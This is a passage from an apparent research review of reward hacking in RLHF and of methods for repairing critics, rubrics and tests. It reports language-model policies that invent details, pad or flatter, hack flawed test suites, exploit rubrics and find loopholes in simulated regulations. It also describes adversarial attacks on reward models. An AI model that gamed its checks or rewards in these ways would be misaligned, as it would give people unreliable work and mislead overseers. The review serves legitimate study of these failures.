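All of these results take a critic as given. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, analyse the repair itself. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts from a reward that a person wrote by hand and adds a learned correction:

repaired reward = original reward + g(s, a, s′),

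where g depends on a state, an action and the state that follows. Each round trains a policy on the current reward, shows people pairs of runs, one from that policy and one from a reference policy, and asks which is better. The answers go into a growing dataset, from which the method fits g again.

Ordinary preference learning could fit g, but when the original reward ranks two runs wrongly, it does not determine whether to raise the better run's reward or lower the worse one's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a term to the loss that favours lowering the worse run's reward, since hacking usually involves behaviour that the reward overrates. Another term keeps g close to zero on runs that the original reward already ranked correctly. Both terms fade over the rounds so that they cannot permanently block a correction that the data support.

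For a version with extra exploration, they prove that the total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. This is a rare theorem about repeated repair, and it implies that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound on that average to about a tenth.

It needs strong assumptions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and people must choose between runs according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Above all, the true return of a run τ must be linear in features that the developer already knows:

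R(τ) = w₁ · φ₁(τ) + … + w_d · φ_d(τ).

The developer can compute every feature φ and is missing only the weights w. For a chatbot, the features might be the number of correct statements, the amount of padding and the amount of flattery. Repairing the reward model then requires estimating only three weights. Each comparison narrows the estimates, and once they are accurate, no new blind spot can form.

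That assumption excludes most of what makes learned critics hard to repair. If nobody listed flattery as a feature, no choice of weights can penalise it separately, and more comparisons won't help. Interactions between features cause a similar problem. A warning may improve a medical answer but clutter a recipe, and a linear formula cannot capture this difference unless somebody has listed "warning in a medical answer" as a separate feature. The features must also be trustworthy. If another neural network counts the correct statements, the policy can exploit that network instead. A neural critic learns its features from data, so it does not satisfy the assumption.

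The constants in the bound can also be large. One factor grows as the logistic curve flattens, which happens when one run is so much better than the other that people nearly always choose it and their answers carry little information. If returns can differ by 10 points, this factor is about 22,000.

The extra exploration is intractable in large problems, so the experiments used a simpler version without it, which the √T bound does not cover. Under a weaker theorem for this version, once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it does at least as well as the reference policy. That theorem assumes noiseless preferences of a particular form, but the simulated judges in the experiments made random mistakes.

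The benchmark had four tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues had also used: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a harder layout of the tomato grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran each method three times and scaled the results so that 0 is the reference policy and 1 is a policy trained on the true reward. Their method finished above 0 in all four tasks. After only two updates, it beat all five competing methods in three tasks and tied with learning a reward from scratch in traffic control. By the end, it matched or beat every competitor in every task.

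One of those competing methods kept the original reward and used the penalties from *Correlated Proxies* to keep the policy close to the reference policy. Repairing the reward worked better. The reference policies here were so weak that staying close to them was not enough, and repairing the reward still worked when the reference policy was random.

The comparison also showed something like a blind spot moving. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced their loss with the ordinary preference loss, the repaired reward began to overrate the reference policy's poor actions, and performance became lower and less stable. Both losses used data from the same kind of comparisons. The ordinary loss corrected the old error partly by raising the reward for the wrong behaviour, while the extra terms in their loss directed the correction at the behaviour that the original reward had overrated.

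They then tested the repaired rewards by training new policies on them, which worked reliably across different random seeds. With longer training than the repair process had used, results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in insulin dosing. The repaired insulin reward therefore still contained errors that a more thoroughly trained policy could reach.

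## Simulations in which the true reward is known

The traffic and insulin simulators can compute the true reward because their programmers defined it in the code. For a chatbot, paying people to grade thousands of answers at every stage of training would cost too much, so researchers use a gold model, a large reward model whose scores they treat as the true reward.

In these simulations, a gold reward model stands in for the true reward. It labels pairs of answers, and researchers train much smaller reward models on those labels. They then train a policy on the scores of one small model while tracking the policy's gold score. Because the gold model can score any answer, they can measure how much each small model's errors lower the policy's gold score without collecting human judgments.

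The design's weakness is that the gold model is itself a learned critic. If it shares an error with the small critic, the simulation counts exploiting that error as a real improvement.

### Curves for a single critic

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this design. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their critics had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They set the original policy's average gold score to zero and measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the original. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

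best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast overoptimisation reduces the gain. Under best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

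Larger reward models had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, so with a larger one the gold score rose about as fast early on but peaked later and higher. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as much data improved results substantially, but making four passes over the same data did no better than making one. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

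These numbers come from GPT-3 models and are now out of date, but the shape of the curve has held up reasonably well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the logarithm in the formula may not mean much.

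Gao and colleagues also calculated what retraining should achieve. Suppose a developer splits the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new critic before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is k times the score for a distance of d/k:

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k).

Retraining therefore adds β · d · log k. For a fixed total distance, the second round adds 0.69 · β · d, the third 0.41 · β · d and the fourth 0.29 · β · d. Under this formula, the gains shrink but never stop. That cannot hold forever, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became short enough, but they left testing this to others.

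### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They asked whether retraining resolves overoptimisation, merely postpones it, or makes it recur in other forms. Each round had four steps:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold model with 7 billion parameters picks the better answer in each pair.
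3. A new critic learns from these labels, always starting from the same pretrained model.
4. The policy trains on the critic's scores for 6,000 steps, with a weak KL penalty. Every 300 steps, the critic and the gold model both score its answers to 2,000 instructions that neither critic nor policy has trained on.

The policy had 410 million parameters, while most critics had 70 million and some had 160 million. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds in each setting, using eight random seeds in nearly every setting and four seeds in one.

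The best setting trained the critic on the labels from all rounds so far and reset the policy to its original state at the start of each round. The gap between the critic's average score and the gold average narrowed with every round, and the gold score at a given KL divergence rose. Most methods gained little after the third round. The clearest change came at large KL divergences. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original state still had positive gold scores there. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every setting.

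Part of the improvement might come from having more labels, since with pooling the fourth critic learned from 4,000 comparisons and the first from 1,000. But Wolf and colleagues also tried training each critic only on the newest 1,000 comparisons, or on a sample of constant size drawn from all the rounds. Both did much better than the first round on the same amount of data, so fresh answers from the current policy helped even without more labels. Pooling did better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

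A thousand comparisons is very little data, though. The critics in Gao and colleagues' experiments needed more than that before they learned anything useful, although those were different models. A developer whose first critic is already well trained may gain less from retraining than these curves suggest.

Combining the critics from successive rounds worked less well than pooling the data. With the small critics, averaging their scores or weights did about as well as using the latest critic alone. With the 160-million-parameter critics, by the fourth round, using the mean or minimum of their scores did almost as well as pooling.

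The policy's starting point in each round made a large difference, and a better critic did not by itself undo what a policy had learned from a worse one. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the critic kept getting new data. By then the policy's answers had lost much of their randomness, which left it little room to explore. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy produced steady improvement on average, but runs that had gone badly wrong did not recover.

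The formula for k rounds assumes that the policy keeps moving outwards from where it stopped, which was the arrangement that worked worst. The test is not quite fair to the formula, because Wolf and colleagues trained well past the peak in each round, whereas a developer following Gao and colleagues' reasoning would take short steps and stop early.

Wolf and colleagues began with three possibilities. Their results rule out one of them, a complete fix, within four rounds. The results also count against another, mere postponement, because the fourth critic withstood an amount of optimisation that had ruined the first-round policies. Retraining therefore achieved what this report calls reduction.

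Wolf and colleagues' curves cannot show whether the remaining errors were old or new. The gap left in round four could come from flaws that every critic shared or from flaws that only the fourth critic had, and the average would look the same. To distinguish these, one could give the fourth critic the answers that the first overrated, and give the first critic the answers that the fourth overrated. Wolf and colleagues report average scores and score distributions, but not this comparison.

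### Equal averages, different distributions

Even if a critic's average score matched the gold model's, the two could still disagree about individual answers. Suppose a critic gives half of a policy's answers a score of 0 and the other half a score of 2, while the gold model gives 90% of them 1.33 and the remaining 10% a score of −2. Both sets of scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, but the gold model rates a tenth of the answers far below the critic's lowest score. If the critic happens to give those terrible answers a 2, further training will produce more of them.

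Wolf and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions. They rescaled both sets of scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as their shapes diverge. In every round, the discrepancy first fell, as the policy's answers came to resemble the critic's training data. At high KL divergence it rose again, fastest in the first round, a change that the averages alone did not reveal. The policy had probably drifted beyond the critic's data by then.

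The discrepancy can also miss errors, because it ignores which answer got which score. If half the answers deserved 0 and half deserved 2, and a critic swapped the two scores, the two distributions would still match perfectly. A low discrepancy is therefore necessary for agreement but doesn't prove it. In the last round, critics trained only on the newest data had a consistently low discrepancy, but the critics trained on pooled data produced policies with higher gold scores.

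### Whether the rounds settle down

Retraining would reach a natural end if the critic stayed the same after being retrained on answers from the policy that had optimised against it. Researchers who study predictions that influence what they predict call such a model performatively stable. Wolf and colleagues point out that the known proof of convergence requires that small changes in the critic cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often breaks that condition, so repeated retraining is not guaranteed to reach a stable critic.

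A policy may also settle on poor outputs even when its reward model is retrained repeatedly. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) simulated a policy that picks a point in a ten-dimensional space, where the true reward has a single sharp peak. They retrained a small neural critic in each of 4,000 rounds on the 50 most recent samples. The policy approached the peak, then drifted away and never reached it. Their explanation is close to the pessimists' view that blind spots move. By the time retraining has corrected one overrated region, they argue, the policy has moved into another that the critic has not been trained on.

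Two changes largely stopped the errors from moving from place to place: using a bigger critic, with 256 units per layer instead of 32, and training on every sample from all the rounds. Extending the memory from 50 samples to 500 did not reliably help. These results fit what Wolf and colleagues found about pooling. One plausible reason is that a critic trained without its old data can lose a correction from an earlier round, which reopens the blind spot. The moving errors were thus a property of small critics with short memories in this simulation, not of retraining in general.

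Gauthier and colleagues also tried to change the policy's incentives. Their method marks down an answer if the latest retraining suggests that the critic had been overrating answers of that kind. They tested it with a one-billion-parameter language model on 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. A judge model preferred the new method's answers 242 times and the ordinary method's 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that used the simulated annotator's own preferences to compute the correction won 440 to 256, but a developer would not have those preferences for every candidate answer. Each version had a single training run, so the 242 to 201 advantage is weak evidence.

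### Larger models and more data

Later simulations have used much larger gold models, though none of those described here repeats the four-round experiment at scale. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, critics with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They asked how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons M. In a simplified model where true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they proved that

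gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, more optimisation can help. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the ceiling, and it does so very slowly. The peak gold scores in their experiments fitted a straight line in √(log M) closely. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

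The proof assumes that the developer picks the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards, so the result may be less discouraging than it sounds for anyone who hopes to repair a critic with more labels. Retraining in rounds breaks this assumption, because each new batch comes from a policy that has already optimised against the previous critic. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work, and their experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, with no policy training.

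In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on readers' votes on stories, and the critics that supplied the training reward were smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger critics generally produced better policies, as scored by the gold model, even when the critic was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best critic had 14 billion parameters and gave its verdict without reasoning first.

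A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicted how well it would train a policy, as in Lyu and colleagues' comparison of two judges. Judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate at every size than those that didn't, but the policies they trained reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge was also better at training policies partway through its own training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than later, when it was 82.3%.

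The same experiments show that a gold model can be trusted only so far. Like the critics, the gold judge answered without reasoning, and it came from the same model family, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, much larger judge, it preferred those policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one run, 94% of the stories from the point with the highest gold rating began with the same line. Readers would notice this repetition, but a judge that sees one pair of stories at a time can hardly do so, and the gold curve kept rising despite it.

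### Where the errors go when the critic changes

To see whether blind spots have moved, one has to read what the policies write. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama policies against Qwen and Llama critics. Both critics were 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs. Two 8-billion-parameter gold models supplied the true reward. After training, the researchers asked each policy ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that do not exist.

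| Policy | Critic | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things | Proxy gain without matching gold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | none (before training) | 10% | 83% | – |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% | 43% |
| Llama | none (before training) | 21% | 95% | – |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% | 61% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% | 66% |

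Neither critic checks facts. The Qwen critic gives higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it made things up. The Llama critic gives higher scores to a show of diligence, and policies trained on it mostly explained how the user could look up the answer. Swapping one critic for the other nearly reversed the behaviour, but the share of the proxy gain that the gold models did not confirm barely changed. This is the clearest case in these simulations of a blind spot moving, although the two critics had the same accuracy and neither was an attempt to repair the other.

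In all these runs, the gold score levelled off rather than collapsing, probably because the KL penalty kept the policies from drifting further. Most of the harm, as measured by the gold models, was therefore wasted optimisation. That measure may understate the harm to someone who relied on the invented studies.

Some of the same researchers then asked whether one can predict where a change of critic will push a policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy and score them with both the old and the new critic. For any feature of the answers, such as length or the number of headings, the forecast is

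change in feature ≈ κ · Cov(feature, new score − old score),

where Cov is the covariance among answers to the same prompt and κ depends on how long and how hard the policy trains. If the answers that gain most from the switch also tend to be long, the policy will write longer answers, whether or not anybody meant to reward length.

Starting from six trained policies, they tested this on eight critics they had altered to favour or disfavour headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. Two of the alterations made summaries more rewarding and headings less so, and answers became uncontrollably long, with 48% and 30% of them hitting the length limit. For the other six, the forecasts from the different starting policies agreed on the direction of 20 changes, and all 20 were correct. The forecast explained 82% of the variation after 200 steps in the features they tracked most closely.

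Harm was harder to forecast. The same calculation, with the gap between proxy and gold score as the feature, ranked the altered critics almost perfectly over the first 30 steps (rank correlation 0.94), but the ranking had reversed by step 200. A developer who chose between these critics after a short trial run would have picked badly. But three real upgrades of the critic kept their order throughout.

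## Closing known exploits and training again

Developers who retrain a critic have often read the policy's outputs, noticed padding or flattery, and want a critic that no longer rewards it. Wolf and colleagues retrained their critic on whatever the latest policy wrote, without singling out exploits. In the most direct test of a targeted repair, Baldo and colleagues listed a critic's exploits and retrained the critic on thousands of examples of them. They then trained a policy against the new critic, and the policy overoptimised that critic too.

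### Penalties written during training

The list of exploits came from Dynalize, a method that Baldo and colleagues designed as an alternative to retraining. It leaves the preference reward model as it is. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's latest responses together with their scores, and looks for bad habits in the responses that training is about to reinforce. If it finds the same habit in answers to at least two prompts, it writes a short description of it, which becomes a penalty. A smaller judge model then checks every response against all active penalties, and the training reward becomes

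reward = critic's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties the response triggers).

Half a point is a modest deduction. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores half a point higher than another has a 62% chance of being preferred.

GRPO compares each response with the mean of its group, so a penalty works only while some responses in the group lack the habit. If 60% of a group have it, a half-point penalty lowers their advantage by 0.2 and raises the advantage of the rest by 0.3. If every response has it, they all lose half a point and their advantages don't change. The penalty therefore has to start before the habit appears in every response.

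Baldo and colleagues tried this on two tasks, training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each. In clinical counselling, the policy writes a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the critic had been trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the policy writes short stories, and the critic had been trained on human preferences between stories. They used external benchmarks as a proxy for the true reward. For counselling, a judge model rated simulated sessions from 1 to 6, and for writing, a judge model scored stories from 0 to 100.

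| Task and training reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Critic's score late in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counselling, critic alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, critic alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Both policies overoptimised when trained with the critic alone. With penalties, the benchmark scores peaked higher and fell less, even though the critic's score ended up lower. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which might have favoured the penalised policy. But when two other models judged the same counselling sessions, their scores put the penalised policy ahead by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, compared with 0.45 from the original judge.

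The habits were often trivial. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. More than 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 listed habits. The penalties fairly clearly reduced these habits, from an average of more than four per reply to below two. Rare habits vanished within a few steps of being penalised, while the most common ones persisted at a low rate.

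The penalties did not generalise much. "Okay" spread just as fast in the run with penalties as in the run without them, until one penalty covered it explicitly.

### Retraining the critic on the list

Dynalize gave Baldo and colleagues a list of exploits and many examples of each, which is what a developer needs for retraining. They made the repair only for counselling. They had at least eight responses from training for each prompt. They chose as the preferred response one that used none of the listed exploits and that the old critic scored in the top quarter, and paired it with a response to the same prompt that used at least one. This gave about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the roughly 30,000 in the original training set.

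The retrained critic's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When a policy trained on the new critic, the policy's benchmark score again rose and then fell while the critic's score kept rising. Adding penalties to the new critic again gave better results than using it alone.

The choice of preferred responses may be part of the reason. They had all scored well with the old critic, so the new pairs trained the new critic to score responses as the old one did, except on the 20 listed habits. If the preferred responses shared an unlisted fault, the new data could have led the new critic to reward that fault even more than the old one did.

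Many of the listed habits are also harmful only when repeated across replies, and a critic that scores replies one at a time cannot detect that repetition. Training the critic on the new pairs can make it treat an opening such as "Okay" as bad in itself, which is a new error, though probably a less harmful one.

### How much the exploits changed

Baldo and colleagues also ran Dynalize with the new critic and got a second list, with 15 habits. They describe these as mostly different from the first 20, and conclude that a policy is likely to find other ways to exploit a critic after developers correct specific biases, which would mean that the blind spots move.

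The two lists support this only in part. About six of the 15 habits closely restate old ones. Two describe asking several questions at once (one has the same title as before), two describe repeating the patient's words back before asking anything, one describes lecturing about the clinical rationale, and one describes questions with a menu of answers. Those blind spots seem to have persisted, although the new training data targeted them. Other habits are new, such as replying with a single word ("Night.") or a generic sign-off. Nearly everything on the first list made replies longer or more elaborate, so the curt replies may come from an overcorrection in which the new critic overrates brevity.

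It is also unclear how much of the difference between the lists comes from the new critic. The model that proposes penalties reads only 32 of the 512 responses in a batch and can add at most one penalty each time, so chance affects what gets onto the list. A second run with the old critic would show how much two lists differ when the critic stays the same, but Baldo and colleagues report no such run. They also used a corrected filter for proposed penalties in the run with the new critic, so they did not compile the two lists in quite the same way. In both runs, the penalties pushed the policy away from each habit soon after it appeared, so the lists may include habits that a policy trained on the critic alone would never have developed.

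Another of their experiments offers a partial comparison. They kept the preference model but changed the task, so that the policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient. The critic could now see the policy's earlier replies and might have penalised repetition, but training on the critic alone still led to overoptimisation. Dynalize found 13 habits. By a rough count, six have close counterparts on the first list, nearly the same proportion as with the new critic, so changing the conversation format altered the list about as much as retraining the critic did.

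When Lyu and colleagues changed the starting policy but kept the same judge, training exploited a different flaw first. Two different lists of exploits are therefore weak evidence that the blind spots have moved. Scoring each critic's exploits with the other critic would test this, as it would for Wolf and colleagues' rounds of retraining, but Baldo and colleagues do not report doing so.

Their experiment shows that one round of retraining on a well-documented list of exploits can fail to prevent overoptimisation, though it covers only one task, with a private critic and a benchmark as the true reward. They describe the shape of the second decline but do not compare its size with the first, so the retraining may still have reduced the harm.

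### Searching for exploits on purpose

Dynalize can only find exploits that the policy already produces. In 2018, Leike and colleagues suggested training agents to search for weaknesses in the reward model. Users would review the failures these agents found and add them to the feedback data. Leike and colleagues warned that even if this fixed the problem, it might require an impractical amount of data.

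Bukharin and colleagues cut the cost by taking people out of the loop. They trained an adversarial policy to write responses that one critic scores highly and a second critic scores poorly. With r₁ for the critic under attack and r₂ for the other, the adversary's reward is

r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y), with λ usually above 1,

as long as r₁ exceeds its average for the original policy's responses to that prompt. Otherwise, the adversary earns less than any response that meets the condition.

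The method assumes that a response on which two similar critics disagree strongly is usually bad. In a simulation with a gold model, disagreement between the critics was almost uncorrelated with the quality of ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for the adversary's responses. Bukharin and colleagues could therefore label the training pairs automatically, marking an above-average ordinary response as better than the adversary's. In each of two rounds, they added about 1,000 such pairs to the data, trained a new critic from scratch and attacked it again.

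The adversarial exploits were crude. Some had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. Ordinary training seldom leads to failures that bad. In the simulation, a policy trained for three times the best number of steps met the strict criterion for a successful attack on only 1% to 3% of prompts, compared with 93% to 100% for the adversary. Training on these extreme cases still delayed ordinary reward hacking, so its effect seems to have extended well beyond those examples, unlike that of the penalty for "Okay".

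This procedure will tend to miss flaws that the two critics share, because the adversary gains little by writing a response that both overrate. In Yue and Vance's experiments, judges from different laboratories shared many of their mistakes, and Bukharin and colleagues' simulated critics differed only in their random seeds.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found less reward hacking with adversarially trained critics. Policies trained on these critics tended to drift less from the original model, and drift decreased as adversarial training got stronger. With the most heavily trained critic, a judge model preferred the policy's answers to the original model's in 57.7% of comparisons and the original's in 37.3%. The judge's preferences did not differ significantly between medium and high training strength. Better answers with less drift suggest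 that adversarial training reduced the critics' blind spots, but the comparison does not show whether the remaining exploits were old or new.

### Repairing rubrics before training

A rubric is easier to repair than a preference model because its criteria are written down. If a bad answer scores too high, a developer can add a criterion that the answer fails. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, by Dai, Liu and colleagues, automates this repair and performs it before the policy trains on the task.

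A language model writes a task, such as a doctor's request for a discharge summary, along with a rubric. An adversary that can see the rubric writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. A copy of the same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric, and a judge model scores both. The rubric passes only if the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher than the adversary's. Dai and colleagues report that nearly 99% of the generated tasks were exploitable.

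When a rubric fails, the model proposes new criteria. A criterion that rewards something stays only if the honest answer meets it and the exploit doesn't, and a criterion that penalises something stays only if the reverse is true. One task asked for a teaching summary about teenagers' injuries to the joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. The exploit earned all 19 of the rubric's points, and the honest answer earned 9, a score of 0.47. The repair added a criterion worth 6 points for stating a specific consequence of one type of injury, and only the honest answer met it. The exploit's score fell to 19/25 = 0.76 and the honest answer's rose to 15/25 = 0.60. This shrank the exploit's lead from 0.53 to 0.16, and a further repair would have to close the rest of the gap.

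For the run with a policy of 9 billion parameters, Dai and colleagues report two results that seem to conflict but come from different samples. On the 2,796 tasks whose rubrics the system rewrote before training, the adversary's mean lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01. During training, the system also repaired rubrics that the policy itself had exploited. The adversary then attacked each repaired rubric and found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, or 84%.

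Both can be true because a rubric counts as failing unless the honest answer wins by a clear margin. An adversary can therefore keep beating rubrics even when its answers no longer outscore honest ones. Repair did little to eliminate exploits, but it greatly reduced how much they gain, which is the closer measure of harm.

The average lead was bound to fall, because the system adopted a rewrite only if a new attack showed a smaller lead than before. A rewrite could also pass because the adversary happened to write a weak answer that time, so the lead against another attack is probably somewhat larger than 0.01. Even a lead of 0.01 means a deliberately useless answer still scored about as well as an honest one. After repair, the honest answer was ahead on 33% of these tasks, up from 0.1%, but it led by the required margin on only 22%.

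Dai and colleagues stopped after two rounds per task to save computation, so their figures don't show whether more rounds would have made most rubrics pass. They then trained on every task, including those whose rubrics the adversary could still beat, because discarding those would have removed nearly four fifths of the repaired tasks.

The repairs seem to have opened few new gaps. Across all their runs, Dai and colleagues collected 12,191 cases in which the policy's highest-scoring answer lost a comparison made without the rubric. A model that audited these cases found only 44 in which the policy had exploited criteria left over from an earlier repair. Not every rubric in that count had been repaired, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most newly found exploits used existing gaps. The policy moved from one gap to another, but the blind spot as a whole got smaller.

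The types of exploit also changed little. In the medical runs, for example, wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion penalised made up 34% of the cases in the first half of training and 32% in the second.

The effect on the trained policy shows whether any of this mattered. On HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians, the 9-billion-parameter policy scored:

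| Training | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.329 |
| Generated tasks and rubrics, no improvement of either | 0.424 |
| Tasks and rubrics improved during training, no adversary | 0.506 |
| The same, with adversary and repair | 0.533 |

The full method gained 10.9 points over plain generated tasks, but the adversary accounts for only 2.7 of them. The rest came from a model that kept rewriting the instructions for generating tasks and rubrics in response to the policy's results. The adversary helped more on the benchmark's difficult tasks, where it raised the score from 0.370 to 0.427. Dai and colleagues compare one training run of each kind, so the 2.7-point difference could partly be chance. Still, the gain is consistent with the exploits' smaller lead, and both suggest that the method reduced the blind spots.

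### What the policy keeps from the old critic

A developer who has repaired a critic can train a fresh policy or continue training the current one. The current policy has already learned to exploit the old critic, and it may keep some of that behavior after the repair.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied this with programming tasks in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They used automatic tests instead of a learned preference critic. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete set with three known flaws, and the true reward was the share it passed in a complete set. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

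A 14-billion-parameter model began to hack persistently, in at least a quarter of its programs, after about 164 steps. At step 180, when the rate had reached 40%, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward.

Three of the copies had two of the flaws closed and one left open. Within 60 steps, programs that exploited the remaining flaw made up 49%, 54% or 61% of the output, depending on the flaw, and 85% to 91% of all hacks in each run. Without any repair, hacking levelled off at about 65% of the output, so closing two of the three flaws made little difference to the overall rate of hacking.

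The repair closed two of the three flaws and added none. The policy then shifted to exploiting the third, which had existed from the start, so strictly speaking its behaviour moved rather than the blind spot. A developer who counted closed flaws would have reported that two thirds of the problem was gone, even though the rate of hacking had risen since the repair.

Beigi and colleagues trained another copy on the true reward for 80 steps. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, so an evaluation at the end of this training would have shown little hacking. When they brought back the flawed tests, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, whereas the original model had taken 164 steps to reach that rate.

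To find out what had survived, Beigi and colleagues repeatedly questioned the model about a fixed set of hacked programs. They asked whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what gap in the tests might explain that. Just before they changed the rewards, the model gave strong answers on all three points for about 74% of the programs. Training on the true reward changed the model's behaviour, but the figure afterwards was still 71%. In a copy that received random rewards instead, it dropped towards 15%, the level of an honest model.

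The comparison between 22 and 164 steps probably overstates the role of this knowledge. By the time the flawed tests came back, the model had trained on programming for some 260 steps, and general practice may have helped it find the exploits sooner. None of the seven continuations included a control model trained on the true reward from the beginning and only then exposed to the flawed tests. Developers also rarely put a flawed test back on purpose. The more realistic danger is that a new critic has a flaw similar to an old one, which an experienced policy could find faster than a fresh policy could.

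This helps explain why resetting the policy in each round worked so well for Wolf and colleagues. The behaviors a policy can find depend on its earlier training, so an old policy can exploit a critic that is adequate for a new one. Resetting also carries a risk, because rewards learned alongside one policy may fail to train another from scratch, as happened in earlier work that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite. They succeeded in training from scratch with their own repaired rewards, but advise training the new policy for the same number of steps as the repair process used.

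### A hundred rounds of patches

Patches can also differ in what they fix. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated regulations, 32 of them by removing the historical amendments from real ones. A policy model reads the rules and writes a plan to earn as many points as possible. Another language model simulates the outcome and calculates the score, so this study does not use a learned preference critic either. Whenever a plan succeeds through a loophole, a language model writes a patch, which is added to the rules for the next round. Plans that violate a patch earn no points.

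Most of their runs lasted 10 rounds, but they extended five to 100:

| Regulation | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round of the best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

The policy kept finding loopholes, but in most of the simulations the best score came early and later plans earned less. As with the rubrics, the number of exploits suggests that the blind spots keep moving, but the amount each exploit earns suggests that they are shrinking. In four of the five simulations, the accumulated rules blocked every plan in the final round, so they may also block honest plans.

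Liu and colleagues found that many of the patches addressed a plan's appearance but not its mechanism. In the drug-patent and credit-card simulations, later plans used wording that fitted the patches but still relied on the same loophole, so the blind spot persisted.

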